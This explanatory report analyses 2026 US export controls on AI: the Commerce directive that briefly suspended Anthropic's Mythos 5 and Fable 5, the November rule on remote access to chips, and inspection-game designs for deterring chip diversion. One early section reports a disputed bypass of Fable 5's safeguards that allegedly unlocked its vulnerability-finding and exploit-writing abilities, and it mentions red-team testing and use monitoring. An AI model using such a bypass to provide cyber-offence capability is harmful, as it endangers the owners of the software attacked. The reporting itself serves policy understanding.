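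US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Diffusion Rule made an exception for permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 allies, but the June directive at first did not.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Mostly vetted organisations | General public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
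| 26 to 30 June | Named partners | No customers |
| From 1 July | No longer under the directive | General public, with extra safeguards |

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Citing public reports, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an American company had warned senior officials that the bypass could give users unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the researchers involved as Amazon's. It also discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

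Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without any bypass. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the directive did not explain the security concern in detail.

Anthropic also defended its general approach. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none had found a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, so it also monitored use and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, no leading company could release new models.

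Anthropic and officials seem to have disagreed mainly about what a small demonstration implied. If the bypass could produce only what Anthropic saw, and other models could produce the same thing, the directive prevented very little harm. But officials may have feared that the same method, or a small variation on it, would produce something much worse. Anthropic's tests made that less likely but didn't rule it out, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders couldn't judge which view was right because neither side had published the full evidence when the models went offline.

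Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### The disputed legal basis

Early accounts were vague about the law behind the directive. Anthropic said only that the government had cited "national security authorities". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

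Mayer Brown describes an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person. Anthropic instead described an order to suspend access, but the immediate effect was the same because Anthropic had no licence.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

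The firm found the second provision a surprising basis for a worldwide restriction. That provision concerns particular countries and uses, but the letter covered every foreign person. A risk that Chinese intelligence might use Fable 5 doesn't obviously justify cutting off a Canadian accountant, unless officials believed that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart. The first provision is broader and might more easily support a worldwide licence requirement, but the government would still have to show that the model was a controlled item and that using it was an export.

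Both points are doubtful. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify what the models were needed for. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. As for access, BIS's earlier opinions that cloud computing was generally not an export were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that authority.

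An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days after imposing them, which left little time for a court to rule on that argument.

### The return of Mythos 5 and then Fable 5

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the partners as government organisations, but Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic's description of them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which is closer to a first-hand account.

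The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. That order makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who would use the model. Commerce could examine a short list of organisations and hold each one responsible for its staff, including foreign ones, but it had no comparable way to examine Fable 5's users. Officials could not tell from the list what the partners' employees asked the model, but Anthropic could keep those records.

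*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. He also said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, and to those who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards. As part of the agreement, Anthropic added safeguards against the risk that the Amazon researchers had identified. These redirected some cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

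The new condition covered how the model responded to any user, so Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality. Officials can test compliance fairly easily, without relying on Anthropic's records, by opening an account and checking whether the known bypass still works. They can't test for every possible future bypass, and Anthropic expected people to find broader ones eventually.

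Some honest users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the weaker model, and said it would try to better distinguish them from misuse.

The restrictions may also do longer-term harm. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own advanced models or buy from less restrictive suppliers. A foreign hospital or bank that had built Fable 5 into its systems lost the service without notice, through no fault of its own, and might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that Washington couldn't switch off.

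### Whether later releases needed approval

The clearest later case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown describes a developer, unnamed but evidently OpenAI, that showed its next models to the government before release. At the government's request, the developer first released them to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The wider release followed in July.

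*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", but Mayer Brown refers to a request. Neither account identifies a licence, letter or other legal order that would have stopped OpenAI from going ahead. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on new models.

OpenAI could presumably have refused the government's request. But Commerce had taken a competitor's model out of service two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to expect a similar letter if it refused, so the difference between a request and an order may have mattered less than usual. The GPT-5.6 case is therefore evidence that the government could influence when a model was released and who could use it first, but not that releases legally needed its approval.

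One advantage of a voluntary preview over the June directive is that officials can raise concerns before millions of people depend on the model. But developers can't know in advance what they must show or how long a review will take. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, partly because large companies might use the process to keep out competitors, but argues that any such process should at least be predictable.

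### The powers that remain

The United States has had no general licence requirement for exporting advanced weights since November 2026. The Diffusion Rule's storage standards ended along with ECCN 4E091, so a developer storing its model on servers abroad can choose its own security measures, unless another control applies or its contracts require more. The January 2026 rule still restricts some weights trained on chips that BIS has licensed for China.

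Commerce can still use the two provisions it used in June, sending another developer a letter about a particular model or imposing an interim control on a technology. A letter is fast and can rely on secret intelligence, but other developers can't tell from it what would get their own models restricted. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds, using a temporary category in its control list for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance which models the government considered dangerous.

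It is still uncertain whether these powers cover people who use a model without receiving its weights. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), though BIS had supported it. If a court decided that remote use was not an export, Commerce could still control the transfer of unpublished weights but might have to rely on developers' cooperation to restrict access.

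The November rule avoids part of this problem by controlling the chips. Holland & Knight report that a chip exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer, even one from an unrestricted country, is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

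## Remote access to chips: the rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could apparently rent thousands of them from a data centre in Malaysia. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, remote access had become "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls on physical chips. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a data centre's supply of chips depends partly on whom it serves.

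The rule is an "interim final rule", which binds companies immediately, though BIS can still change it after public comment. It follows an executive order in using "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what most people call AI.

### Twelve million TPP

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it has knowledge that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

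An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, to cross the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, both newer Nvidia chips, would be enough. Even at peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. The threshold therefore covers many customers who couldn't train a model of that size in a reasonable time, though they could still run or fine-tune a finished one.

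According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted-country companies receive at a data centre, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. BIS also combines "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", so an operator couldn't stay under the limit by running 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan as a single system.

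But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would have 7,000 in total, and no operator would be over the limit. If it connected the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked. It wouldn't need to connect them to run a finished model for its own customers.

TPP also measures speed, which is an odd basis for a limit on rentals. Under a literal reading, renting out 800 H100s for a day crosses the threshold but renting out 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets more than 300 times as much computing.

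The licence requirement applies to the data centre as a whole. If 800 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s already serve a Chinese company, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send more chips there, even if the new ones are for a Japanese bank. This gives BIS considerable leverage over any operator that wants to expand a data centre. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review, so BIS has no such leverage there.

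### Conduct after delivery

Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and its supplier needs no licence. Two years later the data centre rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved, and the supplier had no reason to expect the rental.

Serving the new customer would change the use of the chips from a permitted one to a prohibited one. The rule counts this as an in-country transfer, so the data centre needs a BIS licence first. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. The rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

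According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the buyer that serving restricted-country companies above the threshold would require one, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the supplier must tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

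A warning costs almost nothing and makes it hard for the buyer to plead ignorance later. The duty to warn also applies to re-exporters and companies making in-country transfers, so a distributor that passes the chips on without a licence must warn the next holder. But a government can't tell from the warning whether anyone has complied, and the same is true of the EU's clause on re-export to Russia.

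A company also can't escape the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. US law normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small amount of American content, but a re-exporter can't use that exemption if it knows that the product is for a data centre over the threshold.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. The deadline is tight because operators must *obtain* the licence by then, and BIS's ordinary process can take 90 days or more.

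It is also unclear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would exempt operators from. An operator that keeps an old customer hasn't changed how it uses its chips, so it is hard to see what would count as a transfer. This may be why BIS threatened such operators with "future export restrictions", since it can refuse them new chips without proving that the existing service is illegal.

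### The presumption against silent data centres

A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must collect information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

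Some data centres will refuse to answer, and others won't know. Note 3 to the new section of the EAR treats either response as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a restricted use, "unless you are able to resolve that red flag before proceeding". Law firms have summarised this sentence in noticeably different ways:

| Account | Is the supplier presumed to know? | Can it resolve the red flag? |
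|---|---|---|
| Text of Note 3 | Yes | Yes, before proceeding |
| Jones Day | Yes | Yes |
| Holland & Knight | Yes | Not mentioned |
| WilmerHale | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A&O Shearman | Not mentioned | It must, before proceeding |
| *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* | Not mentioned | It must, before proceeding |

Jones Day's account is closest to the text. A supplier that relied only on Holland & Knight might think that a refusal leaves it no choice but to apply for a licence or abandon the sale. One that relied only on A&O Shearman would know it had to investigate, but might not realise how much easier the presumption makes BIS's case if the supplier ships anyway.

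Suppose a data centre refuses to discuss its customers, but its building permit and power supply show that it could run at most 500 H100s. If it has no linked sites, it can't exceed the threshold whoever its customers are, so the supplier could reasonably treat the red flag as resolved and go ahead. The words "before proceeding" suggest that evidence the supplier finds after shipment would come too late to remove the presumption.

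BIS's older guidance treated an unresolved red flag as evidence from which officials might infer knowledge. The new presumption goes further, because silence alone may say fairly little about a data centre. Suppose 10% of data centres are over the threshold. If 80% of those withhold customer information, and so do 20% of the others for reasons of confidentiality, a data centre that withholds it has about a 31% chance of being over:

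0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31

That is hard to describe as the "high probability" that the knowledge test normally requires. The better justification for the presumption is that it gives the supplier a strong reason to insist on answers and the data centre a reason to provide them. However, it does nothing about a data centre that lies convincingly, so an honest operator bound by a confidentiality agreement could lose its chips while a dishonest one with a list of false customers receives them.

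### The five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of how the data centre will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

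Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that ships on 30 November may have only one day to file it.

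If the Malaysian data centre in the invented sale belonged to an American cloud company, the servers could therefore go there without this licence. BIS could use the reports to keep a running total of the computing power each American company has in Malaysia, but it would learn much less about who rents that power. The cloud company would still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, because the exemption covers only the country-based requirement.

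BIS presumably trusts American owners more because it can investigate and punish their parent companies at home. But the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones, which must wait for a decision on every licence.

### The United Arab Emirates

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more favourable group for export controls, but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips except for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these recipients as Emirati government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

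The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS for a new approval, which would depend partly on their compliance record. The expiry date lets BIS reconsider without proving a breach, and the companies know that officials will soon look at their conduct. According to A&O Shearman, the November rule leaves the list in place, and BIS will generally approve applications from other recipients in the Emirates.

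Being on the list doesn't appear to exempt G42 from the limit on serving Chinese companies, because that limit applies worldwide and the rule allows no licence exceptions to it.

### Recommender systems

A data centre may provide unlimited computing power to a restricted-country company for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

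To qualify for the exception, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to Legal 500, the exception doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models. A Chinese retailer that added a generative model to its recommendation system to write product descriptions could therefore lose the exception.

This condition is hard to check. The same H100s can run a shoe retailer's product recommendations during the day and train a language model at night without changing location or owner. The supplier has to file the report, but only the operator and its customer can see what the chips are doing.

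### Whether the statute covers a computing service

The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule considerably narrows, but does not overturn, BIS's earlier advice that computing services fall outside the EAR. A company in Singapore can still rent H100s to a German hospital without a licence for the service.

Congress had been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers to regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, Crowell reported. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Act had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

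Because BIS had supported the Act, WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows all of the November rule. A challenger could argue that BIS has taken a power it asked Congress for and did not receive.

The government's best reply is that the rule regulates chips. BIS already controls exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and its definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use. Congress may also have considered the Act to remove doubt, in which case the Act's failure to pass would show little about existing law.

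That reply is strongest when a supplier ships chips to a data centre that it knows is over the threshold, because there is an export to regulate. It is weaker when a Japanese operator signs a new customer, and weakest when an operator keeps an existing one. A court could uphold the control on shipments and strike down the other two. BIS could then still cut off future chips, but would have no power over computing on chips already delivered.

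### What "for an entity" has meant since 2023

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains that since November 2023, the EAR has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies weren't sure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in 2026 guidance that it still covered restricted-country companies anywhere in the world.

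That guidance helped a supplier selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. But many suppliers were selling to Malaysian companies that rented computing power to Chinese customers. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS said that "for an entity" had always included exports on behalf of a restricted-country company, and that this covers a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power.

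This older control, as BIS now reads it, overlaps with the new one but catches different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

BIS's reading of "for an entity" is reasonable. If a Chinese company pays for chips and has a Malaysian firm take delivery, it is natural to say that the supplier exported them for the Chinese company. It is harder to argue that companies should have known about the 50% test since 2023. The test doesn't follow from those three words, and BIS's advice that computing services fell outside the EAR was still available. BIS also warned in May 2025 about training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which would have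 been strange uses to single out if most large rentals to restricted-country companies already required a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A supplier that discloses may be admitting to an offence that a court later finds never existed. But if BIS is right, a supplier that stays silent risks a larger penalty, and any supplier in violation might also have to stop servicing the chips.

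### Tracing customers' customers

BIS uses the phrase "for an entity" in the new control as well. According to Holland & Knight, the phrase extends the control to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. The supplier is responsible if it has reason to know of the arrangement.

A data centre can look up who owns its direct customers, but it will often have to rely on them for information about their own customers. Suppose three resellers each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre and pass them on to different Chinese companies. Each reseller is well below the threshold, but their chips add up to about 14.2 million TPP. None of the resellers can see this total, and the data centre can calculate it only if all three tell the truth about their customers.

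It is also unclear how much computing to count when only a small part of a customer's business involves China. A Canadian company might rent 1,000 H100s, build a customer-service model, and sell it worldwide, including to one Chinese airline. Counting all 1,000 would put the data centre over the threshold because of one sale that its operator probably never heard about. It would be fairer to count only the computing that served the airline, but there may be no record of it.

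A data centre doesn't have to be certain who is using its chips. It can require resellers to name large customers, ask about ownership, and reserve the right to cut off anyone who gives false answers. These measures would probably catch a large Chinese company that rents through an obvious intermediary, but are unlikely to catch one that hires an independent foreign developer and keeps the contract confidential.

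### Reactions to early December 2026

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale see the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS officials will still have to decide what the rule's undefined terms mean.

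Governments in the newly listed countries have reasons to cooperate. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or less favourable status under US export law. Singapore has offered to help with checks, and Malaysia has promised closer control of its data centres.

Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide, and TSMC has reportedly delayed some shipments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12-million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences.

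## Setting conditions when the later transfer cannot be seen

Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers must ask data centres about customers whom the data centres may not know themselves. Governments have faced versions of this problem since the arms-control talks of the 1960s, which led to a branch of game theory about inspectors who cannot make as many visits as they need. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys that work, which suggests several ways to write a condition when officials will probably never see the transfer that would break it. The chip prices, profits and probabilities in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.

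### What silence proves

A clean record is only weak evidence that a buyer has kept its chips when few diversions are discovered. If 10% of buyers divert their chips and someone reports 5% of those diversions, the absence of a report about a buyer lowers the probability that it diverted chips from 10% to only about 9.5%.

Each additional year without exposure only slightly lowers the estimated chance that a buyer is diverting chips. If a diverting buyer has an independent 5% chance of being exposed each year, ten years without exposure lower the estimate to about 6%. That is probably too low, because a scheme that goes undetected in its first year is likely to be well hidden.

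Illegal chip transfers can go undetected for a long time. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to authorise chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators reconstructed this and similar cases months or years later from shipping and payment records, with no data from the chips themselves.

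### Sampling and borrowed chips

An inspection provides much better evidence than an absence of reports. As in the Malaysian example, a random sample of 60 chips has about a 95% chance of revealing a 5% loss, such as 50 missing chips out of 1,000. Detecting a 1% loss with the same confidence would require checking about 260 of the 1,000.

This result holds only if the operator cannot fill in for the missing chips. If it can borrow 40 chips for the visit, only ten are missing and the chance of detecting a missing chip falls to about 46%. If it can borrow all 50, inspectors will find none missing. Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspections and short-notice return requests as highly effective, and checks of export documents as weak.

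The inspector also needs an up-to-date list of chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now, and that ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Operators also replace chips that fail. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a sample of 60 chips from a year-old list would include at least one that had since been replaced in about 24% of data centres with honest operators.

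*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of inspection error, false alarms and missed violations. A false alarm harms an honest buyer, while a missed diversion harms the exporting country. Officials who worry only about missed diversions will tend to choose conditions that are hard on honest buyers.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If diverting a chip earns $20,000 and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed:

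$20,000 / 0.1 = $200,000 per chip

BIS probably can't impose that. IAPS's *Issue Brief* says BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, which would be $60,000 for a $30,000 chip. A fine of that size deters a $20,000 gain only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. Prison also deters people whom American courts can reach, and losing future supply deters a company that wants more chips. Neither is likely to deter foreign owners who plan to close their shell company after one deal.

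Deterrence depends on the buyer's estimate of the chance of being caught. A smuggler who believes that chance is 2% would need to face a penalty of $1 million per chip to be deterred. Publicizing successful inspections can therefore have some of the same effect as carrying out more of them.

### Penalties that come after the gain

A government usually discovers a broken promise after the buyer has benefited. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models this problem for prizes such as grants and scholarships. An official awards the prize based on what applicants say about themselves, learns the truth later, and can then destroy only part of what the winner gained.

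Suppose a licence is worth $10 million to a buyer, and BIS could take away $3 million of that after discovering a lie. A buyer with barred customers will admit to having them only if an honest application is at least 70% as likely to be approved as a false one. No licensing office would approve buyers who admit this that often, so BIS should expect some buyers with barred customers to lie.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider an official who can pay to check a claim before handing over a prize, and who gives nothing to a liar caught by the check. The essential difference between this model and Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's is how much of the prize the official can recover. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk observe that the timing of the check is not essential, because the two models would be equivalent if checks were costly and the official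 could always recover the whole prize.

An operator can cut off remote access at once and BIS can stop the next shipment of chips, but nobody can reliably recall weights. A buyer who copies a model on the first day and is cut off after six months loses only later versions. That is a serious loss for a company selling an up-to-date AI service, but it hardly matters to someone who wants the model for a cyberattack that the old version can carry out.

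### Eight designs compared

| Design | What officials must observe | Who bears a false alarm | Chips | Weights | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | Whether earlier deliveries are still in place | Buyer, through delay | Good early on, weak near the end | Only for later versions | Good, as short renewals |
| Deposit | A breach that an arbiter can confirm | Buyer | Good if checks are nearly certain | Poor | Fair, with audits |
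| Seller liability | An item or account in the wrong hands | Seller, then its customers | Fair | Poor unless a marked copy surfaces | Good if the seller runs the service |
| Presumption against silence | Whether an answer arrived | Honest companies that can't answer | Good | Fair, for security records | Fair; false answers may pass |
| Informant rewards | A report with evidence | The accused company | Good for large schemes | Fair | Good where many staff know |
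| Agreement between governments | The host's inspections and records | Companies in the host country | Good with a willing host | Poor | Fair |
| Renting instead of selling | Who the customer is and how much it uses | The customer cut off | Supplier keeps the chips | Developer keeps the original | Resale remains possible |
| Refusal | Nothing about the refused buyer's later conduct | Honest buyers | Stops sales, not smuggling | Best, apart from theft | Stops only customers officials can identify |

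### Shipments in instalments

Suppose a data centre wants 10,000 chips, and the exporter sends them in ten batches of 1,000. The exporter releases each later batch only after an inspector has checked a sample of the chips already delivered. The sample has to include chips from every earlier batch, because otherwise the buyer could divert a batch as soon as it passed inspection.

If the buyer diverts the first batch and is certain to be caught, it gains $20 million but loses the other nine batches, which are worth $27 million to it if honest use earns $3,000 in profit per chip. Diversion therefore doesn't pay. After the second batch, however, the buyer could gain $40 million by diverting everything it has, and would give up only $24 million. In this example, the promise of more chips no longer deters diversion after about 1,300 have arrived.

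Instalments are therefore most useful as a test of new buyers. A company that plans to disappear with the chips will get 1,000 instead of 10,000. Instalments also work well for a growing company that expects to keep buying for years, because it would lose future deliveries if it broke the conditions. However, they delay deliveries to honest buyers. If each check takes 30 days, the tenth batch arrives nine months late.

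Buyers also shouldn't be able to tell when the checks are over. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how to spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector has one visit to make in four quarters, and the buyer loses as much from getting caught as it gains from a successful diversion, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit hasn't happened yet, the probability should rise to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The inspector doesn't need to know whether the buyer has already diverted something undetected, because the best schedule is the same either way.

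If the inspector commits to this schedule, the buyer's best response is to comply until the visit and divert chips afterwards. The visit has a 60% chance of coming early enough to leave at least one quarter afterwards with no inspection. An independent 25% chance of a visit each quarter would also average one visit a year, but the buyer would never know that it was safe to divert chips.

### Deposits

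The buyer pays a deposit to a third party, which returns it if the chips pass their checks over an agreed period. The deposit can grow with the number of chips delivered, which fixes the main weakness of instalments. It can also penalize shell companies that would have no assets left to pay a fine. A deposit goes beyond Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, in which the official can only take back the prize.

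If discovery is certain, the deposit has to exceed $20,000 per chip to deter a buyer from diverting everything. If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, it has to exceed $200,000, several times the price of the chip. Deposits are therefore practical only with frequent, reliable checks.

Even with a deposit of $20,000 per chip, a buyer that borrows the money at 8% interest pays $1,600 per chip each year. A large cloud company could afford that more easily than a university. A bank or insurer could guarantee the money instead, and would then have its own reason to investigate the buyer. Since a false alarm could cost an honest buyer millions, an arbiter independent of the exporting government should decide whether a breach has occurred.

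Deposits are much less useful for weights, because the arbiter might never learn of a copy that someone runs privately.

### Making the seller liable

As Avellar and Grunewald note, the knowledge test usually protects Nvidia and server builders if a reseller diverts their chips. A stricter law could make sellers pay for every diverted chip, regardless of what they knew. Officials would then need to show only that a chip with a particular serial number had reached a barred party.

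Suppose the payment is $200,000, 5% of the chips sold to a certain buyer will be diverted, and the authorities trace one diverted chip in ten. The seller's expected cost is then $1,000 per chip sold to that buyer. The seller could charge more, investigate the buyer or refuse the sale. Some of the cost would fall on honest buyers in countries with a smuggling problem.

The larger drawback is that a seller that must pay for every discovered diversion has an incentive not to discover any. The knowledge test limits this incentive by covering wilful blindness, and a strict-liability law would probably need a much lower payment for diversions that the seller reports itself. Such a law would also have to deal with long supply chains, in which a few large distributors handle many of the sales but sell on to numerous small resellers around the world.

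A company that rents out its own chips is easier to hold liable because it can see each customer's account. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

### Counting silence against the buyer

Officials can require the buyer to keep showing that no diversion has happened, rather than wait for someone to report one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself support a presumption of a violation. An agreement could also define non-cooperation as a procedural breach, which would be fairer because officials could act on a missing answer without claiming that the buyer had diverted anything.

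A missing answer is stronger evidence of diversion when honest buyers can easily answer. Suppose 10% of data centres divert chips, and officials ask all of them for proof that randomly chosen chips are on site. If 99% of the honest ones can supply it but only 20% of the diverters can, a missing answer raises the chance of diversion from 10% to about 90%. If only 80% of the honest ones can do so, the chance rises to about 31%, as in the earlier example of data centres that withhold customer information. The American presumption against those data centres would therefore be more reliable if BIS gave them a confidential way to answer.

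Officials also learn more from being given proof than from silence. When 99% of honest data centres can answer, a satisfactory reply lowers the estimated chance of diversion from 10% to about 2%.

### Paying informants

Smuggling thousands of chips takes many people. If ten employees know about a diversion and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as fairly simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. One employee can copy a model alone, but if a company builds a business on stolen weights, more people will need to know about the theft.

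The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collects because of their information. Foreigners could claim the reward, which matters because most witnesses are abroad. Informants could report anonymously, although they might have to give their names to be paid. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

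The bill also guards against abuse. Informants would receive an award only if they submitted their information under penalty of perjury, and Commerce could bar people who repeatedly made reports that were not credible. Compliance staff couldn't claim an award for what they learned at work unless they had told the company at least 120 days earlier, with exceptions such as when they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation.

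The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), a sponsor. It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

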